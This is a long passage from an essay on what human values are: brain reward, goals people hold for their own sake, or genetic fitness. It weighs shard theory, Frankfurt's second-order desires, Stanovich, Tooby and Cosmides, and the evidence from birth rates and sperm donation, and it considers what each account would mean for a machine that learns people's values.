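The words "for their own sake" separate this proposal from the brain-reward reading. Suppose a girl goes swimming because her grandfather buys her ice cream afterwards. If she stops when the ice cream stops, swimming was only a means to it. If she still swims at forty, swimming has become one of her values, even though she started for the ice cream. Sotala allows for both outcomes but says little about what determines which one occurs. A defender of brain reward can reply that a value function is a forecast of reward, and that a forecast which no longer comes true is wrong. But the swimmer isn't forecasting ice cream, and she knows there won't be any.

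Sotala also sketches a value learner. It would first find out what a particular person gets reward from, then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use this map to rank possible outcomes. When unsure about an outcome, it would estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it, and so how much the person would come to value it. That step could lead the machine to choose the electrode again, since people living under the current would get a great deal of reward. To prevent this, Sotala adds a rule that the machine must also judge its own actions by the person's values. If having their brains rewritten goes against the couple's values, the machine may not do it. This rule protects them only if the machine uses the values they have before it changes anything.

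### Inherited drives or learned ones

Sotala's account leaves open how much of what people care about is inborn. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues that much of it is. He asks why evolution, which selects only for copies of genes, didn't produce people who care only about copying genes. In principle, such people wouldn't need hunger or curiosity. They would eat because they wanted descendants and knew that starving people leave none.

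Yudkowsky argues that evolution didn't make people pursue fitness itself because it can't redesign a brain from scratch. For millions of years before any animal could reason about distant consequences, brains had learned from rewards for things such as eating, mating and scaring off rivals. When human ancestors began to reason more generally, using that reasoning to pursue the existing rewards took a much smaller change than replacing them all with the idea of inclusive fitness, which biologists worked out only recently. Selection for fitness alone therefore produced many separate desires, which he calls "a thousand shards of desire". People now love chocolate, Bach and their children whether or not doing so helps them reproduce. Yudkowsky finds a life devoted to copying genes dull. He admits that the tastes behind this judgment also came from evolution, but sees no reason to give them up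 because of that.

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner used the word "shard" for a learned influence on a person's decisions. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research center where Turner worked, illustrates their theory with a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuits, and the brain strengthens whichever thoughts led up to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. Several shards may be active at once, each inclining the person toward the kinds of plans that strengthened it. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, introduced the theory as a search for what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

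In shard theory, reward shapes a person's goals but is not itself a goal. The smile changed the person's values so that they now care about the friend. Pope and Turner also doubt that genes could specify such a value directly. A concept like "friend" forms during life, at no predictable place in the brain, so the genome can't contain instructions to attach love to it. Byrnes makes a similar point about insults. Twin studies find that genes influence political attitudes, but genes could do this by affecting how parts of the brain learn, without encoding any attitude.

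The theories overlap, because Yudkowsky's animals learn and Pope and Turner's learners inherit some rewards. They still lead to different expectations:

- If Yudkowsky is right, people everywhere should have much the same basic desires, including abstract ones such as a taste for elegance or challenge. Someone who grew up without puzzles should take to them fairly readily. In shard theory, a taste for challenge needs a history of rewarded challenges, and people with different histories could lack it altogether.
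- Shard theory predicts that values depend on context. A man may be generous at home and stingy at work because his generosity formed around a kitchen table. Nothing in Yudkowsky's argument implies this.
- Shard theory explains why people who have never tried a powerful drug can know that it would be rewarding and still not want it. No shard has formed around the drug, while those for family and work push against it. Yudkowsky's desires are also for things like music and not for a signal, but he doesn't say why a brain that reasons about how to get its rewards would stop there.

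The monkeys that worked for a view out of a window are evidence that curiosity is inborn, at least in a simple form. But some cultures encourage curiosity in children and others discourage it, which suggests that learning determines how far it develops. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares shard theory with research on human learning and finds that it fits conditioning well but leaves out top-down influences. For example, someone may give up eating octopus after reading one article about how clever octopuses are. Pope and Turner could reply that the article activated a concern for animals the reader already had. Even so, a single act of reasoning would have changed what the reader wants at every future meal.

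The dispute matters to anyone designing a machine that learns people's values. If people share a long inherited list of desires, designers could write down most of the list and have the machine learn only how much weight each person gives each desire. If people build their values from experience, the machine also has to learn what those values are.

### What happens when the reward stops

If reward only teaches people what to pursue, they should keep pursuing it after the reward stops. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studied this with simulated agents. Each agent moved around a 5 × 5 grid containing three obstacles and a green square, all placed at random. An episode lasted 20 steps. Turning carried no penalty, each forward move carried a penalty of 0.045, and a simulated caregiver gave the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached the green square. Reaching the square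 in four forward moves therefore gave a total reward of 0.4 − 4 × 0.045 = 0.22.

After 6,000 episodes, the researchers removed the caregiver. An ordinary agent soon stopped going to the green square, because it was still learning and the same route now gave it a reward of −0.18, while turning on the spot carried no penalty.

A second agent had an extra network that learned, while the caregiver was present, to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each situation. When the caregiver left, those predictions took over:

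U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Here U is what the agent tries to accumulate, Rₑ is the penalty for moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the network's prediction. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after the caregiver leaves. In ten runs, these agents kept reaching the green square at the same rate as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal reward also helped agents learn new things. Some agents trained with one obstacle, then spent another 6,000 episodes without the caregiver among five obstacles. Measured by the reward the caregiver would have given, they did better than agents that had stopped learning when the caregiver left, and not measurably worse than agents that still received the caregiver's reward. In another version, the caregiver rewarded an agent only when a second player reached the green square, which required the agent to move a boulder out of the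 way. Agents with the internal reward kept clearing the path after the caregiver left.

The ordinary agent's failure is awkward for the simplest form of shard theory. A brain that never stops learning should unlearn any habit that takes effort and no longer brings outside reward, unless something inside the brain keeps rewarding it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner give their agent such an internal reward. This makes it a seeker of reward after all, but of a reward it learned from someone else. A helper who counted only the rewards built into the environment would advise the lone agent to stay where it was and let the other player wait behind the boulder.

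Internalization can also go wrong. When the researchers trained the network on a twelfth of the data, internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agents reached the green square less often because they had found loops that their faulty networks scored highly. People may likewise end up with poor copies of the goals their parents meant to teach, but that alone doesn't make the goals any less their own. Unlike these agents, though, a person can notice that she is stuck in such a loop and might decide that it isn't what she cares about.

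### Inferring values from other values

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that if a caregiver had praised their agent for moving the boulder instead of for what happened next, the agent would have learned to value moving boulders. It couldn't have told a means from an end. The philosopher de Font-Reaulx thinks value learners are prone to the same mistake about people (*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, 2025).

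His example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. A machine may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding, when in fact she wants it only because it makes flu less likely. He writes the value of an outcome o as its intrinsic value, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that matter to the person:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

The impact of o on x is the expected value of whether x happens if o occurs, minus that expected value if o doesn't occur. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −100 and no flu a value of 0, and believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 20% to 5%. The impact of being vaccinated on flu is then −5 − (−20) = 15. If a sore arm has an intrinsic value of −2, being vaccinated is worth 15 − 2 = 13 to her.

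If Miriam then learns that she is already immune, the impact falls to 0 and the shot is worth −2. A machine that had recorded 13 as her reward for being vaccinated would still book another appointment, while one that had recorded her reasons would cancel it.

The criticism applies to only some uses of inverse reinforcement learning. The method distinguishes reward from value, and if its designers include flu among the possible situations and model how vaccines work, it can infer from a flu shot that the person wants to stay healthy. It gives wrong results when designers leave out such connections or treat "reward function" as another name for preferences.

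Knowing the connections also lets a machine infer values that no behavior has revealed. De Font-Reaulx has never found a scorpion in his bedroom, so his own behavior has never shown that he would mind one. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not find one there tonight, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and scorpions sting. The same reasoning covers new technologies and unprecedented disasters, where there is no past behavior to learn from. It works only if the machine also knows what people believe, since the probabilities in the formula are Miriam's own. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help someone smoke if that person wouldn't want to knowing the risks, which is a question about idealized preferences.

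A chain of reasons has to end somewhere, and de Font-Reaulx ends it in experiences, which people evaluate as good or bad. Everything else gets its value by leading to good experiences. This account suits the brain-reward reading, and it can explain why people want to avoid the flu. It doesn't fit a mother who writes a will so that her children will be provided for after she dies. She won't experience the outcome, so her wish can't be a forecast of her own future reward. She also wants more than the comfort of thinking about it now. If a lawyer offered to keep the money and give her a pill that made her certain the children would get it, she would refuse, even though the pill would bring her just as much comfort.

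### Goals that divide up experience

De Font-Reaulx assumes that a machine already has the right outcomes to assign values to. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that goals determine which outcomes a person distinguishes. They define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. If a person's goal ranks two distributions equally, both belong to the same "telic state" (from the Greek *telos*, "end").

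For example, someone can walk to the park by six routes. If they only want to get there, all six belong to one telic state, and their differences can be ignored. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes divide into those that pass the café and those that don't. A value learner that tracked only distance and traffic could observe this person for months without registering whether each route passed the café, which is the distinction that explains their choices.

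Ranking distributions can also express goals that a simple reward function can't. Suppose the couple have one concert ticket and two nieces who both want it, and they would rather toss a coin than give it to either. If they value the older niece going at a and the younger going at b, the coin toss has an expected reward of (a + b)/2, which can't be more than the larger of a and b. So no choice of a and b makes the toss better than both alternatives. The designers could fix this by adding a reward for deciding fairly, but only if they already knew that fairness mattered to the couple.

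Amir and colleagues also ask how people choose their goals. If goals determine what is worth having, it seems circular to choose a goal because it is worth having. They suggest that people favor goals they can act on. A chess player in the opening does better to aim for control of the center than for checkmate, because checkmate is too far off to plan for. This explains why people choose manageable goals, but not why someone takes up the cello instead of Portuguese when both are manageable. The framework's support so far comes from worked examples and earlier brain research, not from new experiments on people.

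### Wanting to want

None of these accounts fully explains the addict who wants a drug and also wants to stop wanting it. Sotala's framework can represent the second wish as a bad feeling attached to the idea of being an addict, but he concedes that it doesn't explain why people act against such wishes.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made desires about one's own desires central to being a person. He called these second-order desires, and called desires to do or have something first-order desires. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* recounts his case of a psychologist who treats addicts and wants to know what craving a drug is like. She wants to have the desire but doesn't want it to make her take the drug. An unwilling addict wants his desire to stay clean to be the one he acts on, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. A "wanton" has no second-order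 volitions and doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. In a passage on a Pomona College course page, Frankfurt says that the unwilling addict's will isn't free because it is not the will he wants to have.

The unwilling addict and the wanton may take the same drug on the same days. A value learner based only on their drug use would treat them alike, but the unwilling addict would be grateful to a machine that locked the drug away, while the wanton might just be annoyed. The same distinction matters on a smaller scale when the couple resolve to eat less sugar and then take more tart.

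The psychologist Keith Stanovich (2004), in *The Robot's Rebellion*, applies a similar idea to conflicts between people and their genes. He accepts Dawkins's description of people as survival machines and thinks most readers haven't grasped how disturbing it is. He finds no comfort in passing on genes to children, because each generation halves a parent's contribution, leaving one thirty-second by the fifth. Elizabeth II descended from William the Conqueror but may have carried none of his genes. Stanovich concludes that people should stop acting as vehicles for their genes and set "their own autonomous goals".

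Stanovich thinks people can do this because their minds contain more than one kind of system. He calls the fast, automatic ones the autonomous set of systems, or TASS. A slower analytic system can override them. *What drives the human*, Prospect's review of the book, gives the example of being tempted by a chocolate bar, when TASS often prevails over a person's best intentions.

In another review, the psychologist Susan Blackmore takes up Stanovich's image of a leash. Genes keep simple animals on a short leash, but a human being is more like a Mars explorer, which has to act much more independently, so much of what people do may serve themselves and not their genes. Stanovich therefore objects when evolutionary psychologists reinterpret apparent errors of reasoning as adaptations, since a habit of thought that helped spread genes may still be a mistake for the person who has it.

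In *Break the shackles of genes and memes*, Thimbleby complains that Stanovich needs more coherent arguments for why people must rebel. The complaint is fair if the rebellion is supposed to follow from biology, because knowing what spreads genes doesn't tell anyone whether to pursue it. But the couple don't need an argument for pursuing their own goals instead of genetic fitness. They already have those goals, and nobody is let down when they ignore fitness. A helper needs even less of an argument, because the couple asked for help.

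### Goals that conflict and change

Serving people's own goals is harder when those goals conflict. Sotala quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's example of abortion, which may feel wrong to someone thinking about the fetus and right when their attention moves to the woman. Haidt thinks that people go back and forth until one side feels right, then stop. Sotala suggests that a value learner could simulate this process to predict which side someone will settle on. He acknowledges that the outcome may depend on which dilemma the person considers first, and that a machine could use this to steer people toward whichever values were easiest to satisfy. He would allow such steering only if their present values approved of it.

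It would be better not to give the machine that job. If the couple are torn about having a child, "torn" describes them accurately, and a helper can tell them what childcare costs without deciding for them. *Broad Picture of Human Values* proposes instead that a single stable utility function lies beneath everyone's changing values and has something to do with flourishing. If that is true, there might be a right answer to find. But until someone can say what this function contains, a machine can't use it to decide whether the couple should have a child.

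Some choices change the goals by which a person would judge them, which raises a harder problem. Amir and colleagues mention becoming a parent. A couple may look forward to years of travel but hardly miss it once they have a child. If the machine goes by their present goals, it may advise against having a child, and if it goes by the goals they would have as parents, it may advise in favor. It also can't safely choose whichever goals would leave them more satisfied, because that rule would clearly favor stimulating their brains with the electrode.

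The best reply is that present goals include goals about how to change. The couple may hope to become parents who are absorbed in their child, and dread caring only about electrical stimulation of their brains. A machine that respected these goals would never have given them the first session with the electrode, so it would not have to decide how to interpret their request for a second. It would also keep updating its estimate of their goals, so that it didn't hold them at forty to what they wanted at thirty.

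### Goals that come from others, and goals people misreport

Much of what people want comes from the culture around them. Haidt gives the example of temples in the Indian state of Orissa, which have zones of increasing purity. Foreigners and dogs may come near the entrance, bathed worshippers may enter the courtyard, and only the priest may enter the inner sanctum. According to Haidt, children who grow up observing such rules come to find ideas of sacredness self-evident. He also suggests that living in a culture between about the ages of 9 and 15 may permanently fix its norms in a person.

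Stanovich thinks culture threatens a person's own goals in the same way genes do. He follows Dawkins in treating ideas as "memes", which spread if they get people to pass them on, whether or not those people benefit. Someone who resists the influence of their genes may still end up spreading ideas that do them no good, as people do when they forward a chain letter.

However, other people influence everyone's goals, so a machine that discounted cultural influence would have no goals left to serve. A narrower test is whether a person would still want a goal after learning how they came by it. The worshipper may know exactly how his childhood gave him a sense of the sacred and be thankful for it. Someone who learns that an advertising agency invented a tradition she has been spending money on may drop it.

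People also give wrong accounts of what they care about. Haidt told subjects a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say it was wrong. Many cite the risk of birth defects, and when someone reminds them of the contraception, they look for another reason. Haidt concludes that people usually construct their moral reasoning after they have made their judgment.

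This is a difficulty for a view that identifies people's goals partly by the reasons they would give. A machine that accepted the first reason these subjects gave would wrongly infer that they had no objection to incest with reliable contraception. But the subjects are mistaken about why they object, and they still object after each reason is corrected. Sotala's account handles this well because it treats the strong negative feeling attached to the concept as the value, whatever justification comes with it. Reports are evidence about goals, and a machine can check them against feelings and choices.

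People's reports of their goals are harder to interpret when they are flattering. A man may say that he gives to charity to help the poor, although he gives mostly when others are watching. The machine could treat being seen to give as his real goal and find him a charity gala, or take him at his word and find him the most effective charity. Frankfurt's distinction favors taking him at his word if he would be ashamed to learn what had been moving him. If he didn't mind and still wanted the gala, that would suggest that being seen to give is one of his own goals.

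### Which part is the person

The remaining objection is that there may be no single person who has these goals. Stanovich divides the mind into an analytic system and many automatic ones. *Shard Theory*, an overview of Pope and Turner's theory, suggests that large shards may be sophisticated enough to negotiate with one another, which would explain why people break resolutions. Amir and colleagues prefer to drop the idea of a fixed, central agent. If "the couple want less sugar" means only that one part of each brain wants less sugar while another wants tart, a value learner needs a reason to favor the first part.

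Stanovich favors the analytic system and Frankfurt favors second-order volitions, but neither is always the better guide. A man who grew up believing that only fools paint might paint at night, enjoy it more than anything else, and wish that he didn't want to. His second-order volition is against painting, as the addict's is against the drug. Yet a friend who helped him stop might be harming him, because his wish to stop may be the least examined thing about him. Critics of Frankfurt similarly ask why a desire should have more authority just because it is about another desire. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. The addict may have done this, but the painter has not yet.

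A more promising reply is that a group can have goals if it has ways of settling its disputes and keeps to the results. The couple have two brains, yet it makes sense to say that they don't want a child this year, because they talked about it and agreed. The parts of one mind have even more reason to reach agreements, since they share a body and can't separate. A person who allows herself tart on Sundays has made such an agreement, and a machine can help her keep it without deciding which part of her is real. The parts of the painter's mind haven't reached an agreement yet, so the machine shouldn't hide his brushes or enter his work in an exhibition.

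## Whether people pursue fitness, and whether evolution set it as a goal

The painter may not know what he wants, but he is clearly not calculating how many descendants each choice would bring him. Hardly anyone claims that people do this. A defender of the fitness reading can answer, as Alexander did, that people needn't know what they are pursuing. In that case the evidence has to come from what people do, above all when their surroundings change and their old habits stop producing descendants. We also have to ask whether natural selection sets goals at all, because if it doesn't, a couple who use contraception can't be failing to meet a goal it set for them.

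### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argued that organisms run mechanisms that raised their ancestors' fitness, rather than aiming at fitness itself. An animal's genes are fixed at conception and were shaped by selection in earlier generations, so the life it goes on to lead cannot have shaped them. When its behavior raises its fitness today, that is because its surroundings resemble its ancestors' in the respects that matter to the mechanism. The mechanism still runs when the surroundings differ in those respects.

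Tooby and Cosmides's main example comes from the kibbutzim, Israel's collective farms, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy. As adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides attribute this to an incest-avoidance mechanism that treats the people a child lives closely with in the first few years as siblings, and later dampens sexual interest in them. This rule worked well among ancestral foragers, because children who grew up together were often close relatives, and the offspring of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. On a kibbutz, the same rule dampened interest between people who were not related. Someone pursuing fitness would have had no reason to rule out a childhood companion they knew was unrelated.

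A researcher who assumed that people maximize fitness would instead look for a way the avoidance increased fitness on a kibbutz. The researcher might suggest that strangers are easier to deceive and so make more manageable spouses. Tooby and Cosmides point out that you can always find such an explanation by adding enough special circumstances.

They also explain why the assumption is tempting. Parts of the mind do pursue goals, as when someone who is cold keeps moving closer to the fire until they are warm. Selection also involves feedback, since designs that lead to more offspring become more common. People can easily confuse the two and attribute the "goal" of selection to the animal it produced.

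Yudkowsky popularized the idea in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, he writes, human taste buds directed people to sugar and fat, which were scarce and valuable. Ice cream now contains more of both than anything our ancestors could find, and bread lacks nutrients that they got from leaves, but taste buds respond as they always did. He compares them to a Phillips screwdriver, which will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because the purpose of turning screws was only in its designer's mind. Taste buds had no designer, and we inherited them from a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and had children.

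Yudkowsky adds that nobody who deliberately aimed at genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. That is an overstatement, because one cookie makes almost no difference to how many children a person has. Better evidence is that people who know what sugar does to them still find it delicious.

Behavior that adjusts to circumstances can also come from a fixed mechanism. Tooby and Cosmides describe a cleaner fish that usually starts life as a female and becomes male when it is the largest fish in its group. The adaptation is the rule "change if you are the largest", and the fish doesn't need to know why it works. So a person who wants fewer children in a crowded city than on a farm isn't necessarily calculating fitness either.

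### Symons and Turke on counting children

The anthropologist Paul Turke thought this picture underrated human thinking. In 1990 he defended researchers who test whether behavior is currently adaptive by counting people's children. He argued that consciousness combines information from many specialized mechanisms to let people imagine how events might unfold, and that it evolved because people with culture keep creating social situations their ancestors never faced. If he is right, people should be able to track their reproductive interests even when their surroundings change, and counting children is a way to find out how well they do it.

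Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, replied that counting people's children reveals very little about how their minds work. People who step out of the way of trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but nobody would study eyesight by counting their children. The count can also mislead. If fever helps the body fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may still have the fewest children, because they were the sickest to begin with. Symons objected to Turke's use of Chagnon's figures on Yanomamö killers for the same reason, because the figures would fit almost any theory of what goes on in a killer's mind.

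Symons also described the Efe, foragers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked, and smoking badly damaged their health. An Efe smoker might walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, for enough to last twelve hours. Heavy smokers ended up with fewer possessions, and men with fewer possessions were less likely to find wives. Symons thought this behavior could be explained without the hidden benefit that someone who thinks people maximize fitness would have to look for, because drugs can act on mechanisms that evolved long before anyone in the forest had them.

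The Efe example also shows what is wrong with Turke's argument. A smoker who makes that trip is planning well in a situation that no distant ancestor faced, but the goal is to get tobacco. Imagination helps people pursue whatever they already want. Symons himself describes people as constantly imagining and planning for the future, but in pursuit of pleasure, status, partners and self-esteem.

Symons also makes the stronger claim that the mind *could not* be a general fitness maximizer. He compares a mind whose only rule is "maximize your offspring" to a chess program whose only rule is "win", which would have no way to choose a move. But a program can have winning as its goal and also contain a lot of knowledge about chess. Similarly, a person could have fitness as a goal and use everything they know about food, money and other people to pursue it. The comparison therefore shows only that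 a fitness goal would not be enough by itself, and finding out whether anyone has one requires looking at what people do.

### Family size in rich countries

Symons thought it was obvious that people do not pursue fitness. Most people in industrial societies choose to have far fewer children than they could, and they know they could have more because they have all met couples of ordinary means with very large families.

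Birth rates have fallen further since he wrote. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put its members' average at 3.3 children per woman in 1960 and 1.5 in 2022. In 2024 the rate was about 1.6 in the United States, 1.2 in Italy and 0.75 in South Korea. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself without immigration.

Small families would still make sense for fitness if they produced more descendants in the long run. Parents with two children can spend more on each child's schooling and leave each a larger inheritance than parents with six. If that helped the children marry well and raise large families of their own, a couple could have more great-grandchildren by having fewer children.

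Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this idea in 2012 with records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. People who had fewer children had more successful descendants, as measured by outcomes such as education and income. This advantage lasted across four generations and was greatest in families that were already well off. But the descendants did not have extra children to compensate, so people who had small families ended up with fewer descendants overall.

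The simpler explanation is that the Uppsala parents wanted their children to do well. Four generations of data from a peaceful and prosperous country can't show what happens over a thousand years, and wealthier families might leave more descendants in the long run if poorer ones die out in a rare famine or war. But defending the fitness reading this way requires evidence of that effect, and the parents would have had to be aiming at it somehow.

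Most people do want children, though, and Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, thinks contraception is a poor example of people abandoning the wishes selection gave them. He cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of those polled neither had children nor wanted any. He also argues that people limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing newborns or letting them die. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are extra workers. In his view, selection gave people many wishes, including one for children, and how they balance these has always depended on their circumstances.

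The essayist Gwern objected that infanticide is no substitute for contraception, because it comes after a long and dangerous pregnancy. Another reader noted that forager societies did not have birth rates too low to replace themselves, as many rich countries now do. Both objections suggest that modern contraception changed more than Sotala allows. They do less to weaken his main point, that the desire for children is real and old. But an adaptation-executer would be expected to have a desire for children that competes with desires for sleep, travel and a career. Someone whose only ultimate goal was fitness would value those other things only to the extent that they led to more descendants or helped relatives have them.

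### Sperm donation as a test

Raising a child takes so much time and money that it is hard to say how many children a fitness maximizer would have. Sperm donation avoids most of this difficulty, because other people raise the child, and the donor is as closely related to that child as to one he raises himself. In reply to Sotala, Gwern pointed to serial donors who have fathered hundreds of children and seem unusual only in wanting to. A man with two children who fathered another 200 would have about a hundred times as many. Yet few men try it, and sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas one would expect men pursuing fitness to pay the banks.

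This evidence is weaker than it looks, because few of the men who apply to sperm banks end up as donors. Banks accept an estimated 1% to 10% of applicants. Of the 11,712 men who applied to Cryos International, a large sperm bank, in Denmark and the United States in 2018 and 2019, fewer than 4% had samples released for use. Even accepted donors may attract few customers. Donors also have to come in regularly and abstain from sex beforehand, which could interfere with finding a partner and having children at home. Many countries limit how many families one donor can help.

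Men as a group also face a limit, because far fewer women want donated sperm than there are men able to supply it. If every man tried to become a serial donor, most would fail, so the fact that most men don't have hundreds of children is no evidence about what they want. But men hardly compete for the chance, and that is evidence. More than half of the Cryos applicants dropped out of their own accord. Men whom the banks reject can also donate privately. One of Sotala's readers put the cost at about $125 per attempt, mostly for overnight shipping, with a 10% chance of pregnancy, or about $1,250 per pregnancy. If recipients were willing, a man pursuing fitness would consider this a very good bargain.

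Sotala replied to Gwern that there were no sperm banks when human desires evolved, so selection never favored a wish to donate to one. That is surely correct, and Tooby and Cosmides explain the kibbutz the same way. But in explaining why men don't pursue fitness in this way, Sotala accepts that they don't.

A few people may come close to pursuing genetic fitness. Some men have gone to great trouble to donate sperm as often as possible, and some fertility doctors have risked prison by secretly using their own sperm on patients. But even these men may just want many children of their own. Inclusive fitness also counts nieces, nephews and cousins, so a man pursuing it would put some of that effort into persuading his sisters to have more children.

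### Soares's offers, and the replies to them

Thought experiments can separate fitness from the things that usually go with it. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a module that does better what the enjoyment evolved to do, such as leading them to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If losing the enjoyment would make them less attractive to partners, the offer includes a change to make up for it. Soares would refuse, and he doubts that readers who refused would do so because they had worked out that accepting would leave them with fewer grandchildren.

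He also asks parents whether nearly everything they value about their children would be lost if the children moved from bodies with genomes to silicon. He then gives a blunter example, in which someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build whatever would spread your genes most effectively. A fitness maximizer would consider this about the best offer it could get.

Most people would immediately refuse this imaginary offer, but their refusal doesn't rule out that they unconsciously pursue fitness. A defender of the fitness reading can say that such people would refuse too, because anyone who accepted would sound monstrous and lose friends and partners. They might even believe their refusal is sincere, as Alexander's theory of self-deception predicts. Men's reluctance to donate sperm is harder to explain this way, since a man can often donate without his friends finding out.

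Another reply is that people are poor fitness maximizers only because their environment has changed so fast. Agriculture, cities and the contraceptive pill all arrived within a short stretch of evolutionary time. Tooby and Cosmides would agree about the speed, since they conclude that the last 50,000 human generations matter about a hundred times more for complex adaptations than the last 500. But fast change is a problem only for someone who depends on inherited mechanisms. A person who had fitness as a goal would not need to wait for selection to change those mechanisms. They could hear about the pill and decide not to take it, just as someone who wants to get to Paris can take the bus during a rail strike.

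Selection also continues today, and it may eventually produce people who want larger families. Suppose that 1% of a population belongs to a group whose couples have six children each, while other couples have 1.5. If all the children follow their parents' example, the group triples in each generation while the rest of the population shrinks by a quarter. After four generations, the group makes up about 72% of the population. In practice, many children leave such groups, which greatly slows the groups' growth.

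Even if it happened, the future population might not be pursuing fitness. Selection would favor anything that led to more births, such as a love of babies, strong religious belief or a habit of forgetting to take pills. People with these traits would have more children than we do, but they would still be executing adaptations, and a new technology could again separate what they want from fitness. None of this would affect what the couple want now.

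Some people defend the fitness reading by including culture. People pass on songs, beliefs and ways of cooking as well as genes, and much behavior that seems genetically pointless makes sense if people are spreading their ideas. A nun who teaches for forty years leaves no children but may leave thousands of former pupils who share her faith. This may be a useful way to study culture, but it changes the claim, because it counts the nun as a success even if she did too little for her relatives to succeed under the original version. A value learner meant to promote both genetic and cultural success would need a way to weigh pupils against children, which genetics could not provide.

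### What selection could put into a mind

Pope argues that selection never had a realistic chance to make people want fitness. Selection acts on genes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. A person's values then form during life, from what happens to that person. So there are two levels of optimization, selection and learning within a lifetime, and selection can affect the second only through genes. Someone who knew exactly how a woman's brain learns, what rewards it and what she had lived through would learn nothing more about her values from her evolutionary history.

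Pope adds that none of our distant ancestors had the concept of inclusive fitness. If so, none of them could value it more than others did, and selection had no differences in that value to act on.

This explains why people don't want inclusive fitness itself, but not why they don't want as many descendants as possible. The idea of having many descendants is ancient. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, points to the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply and to noble families' concern with their bloodlines. Selection could have favored people who cared about descendants above everything else, but apparently it did not do so very strongly.

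Turner argues that genes can't easily attach love to a learned concept such as "friend". This helps fill this gap, because "descendant" is a learned concept too. Genes can more easily make sex pleasant and babies appealing, and until recently, people who wanted those things had descendants anyway.

In a comment on Soares's essay, Turner uses the same idea to question Soares's concession that selection would already have made any small change to human psychology that greatly raised a person's fitness. Turner argues that selection can't directly adjust something as specific as a person's willingness to cheat when the gain is large and the risk is small. If he is right, there may be many small changes to people's motives that would give them far more descendants but that selection has never been able to make.

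### Fitness as a measure of selection

Even if Pope is right, selection could have had an objective that it failed to pass on. Sotala denies that it had one. He asks readers to imagine breeding moths for a light color. Out of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for lightness, 48 carry one and 16 carry none. The breeder likes the look of all the moths with two copies, three quarters of those with one and half of those with none, and lets the moths he likes breed. Each of them passes on 100 gene copies.

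The population started with 120 copies of the light variant and 80 of the dark one. The breeding moths pass on 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. That gives the light variant a fitness of 5,400/120 = 45 and the dark variant a fitness of 2,600/80 = 32.5. The difference between these values measures how strongly the breeder selected for lightness, but the breeder was not selecting for fitness. The arithmetic would be the same if birds did the selecting by eating the moths that stand out against the tree bark.

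*Concepts of fitness and selection*, a paper on evolutionary theory, reaches a similar conclusion. It examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each one measures the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution can do without the word "fitness".

What selection favors can also reverse. In England, dark peppered moths became more common when soot blackened the trees, and light ones returned when the air became cleaner. Some bacteria make both a poison that kills their competitors and an antidote that protects them. Once only bacteria with the antidote are left, making the poison wastes energy, so selection favors those that stop. When no bacteria make the poison, the antidote is a waste too, and it disappears. Then the poison works again, and the cycle can start over. Selection can even lower average fitness, as when bushes evolve trunks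 that shade their neighbors and eventually become a wood of trees that all produce less fruit than the bushes did.

Some of Sotala's readers thought he had only described the same thing in other words. If animals grow long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat, one can say that selection favors different coats at different times, or that it has always favored "whatever coat suits the weather." With enough conditions added, fitness becomes one very long rule that never changes. One reader compared this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which needs different tactics against different opponents but always aims to win. Sotala answered that AlphaGo's training always rewarded it for reaching a winning position, whereas selection rewarded the bacteria for making poison and later for not making it.

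The readers are right that one can describe all selection as favoring fitness, but that description holds whatever the outcome, because biologists call whatever spreads fit. AlphaGo is different because people at DeepMind wanted it to win and specified what counts as winning. When it loses, it falls short of the standard they set, whereas bacteria that stop making poison haven't fallen short of any standard. Similarly, one can describe water as always moving toward the lowest point without implying that a mountain lake has failed by not reaching the sea.

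### Humans as an evolutionary success

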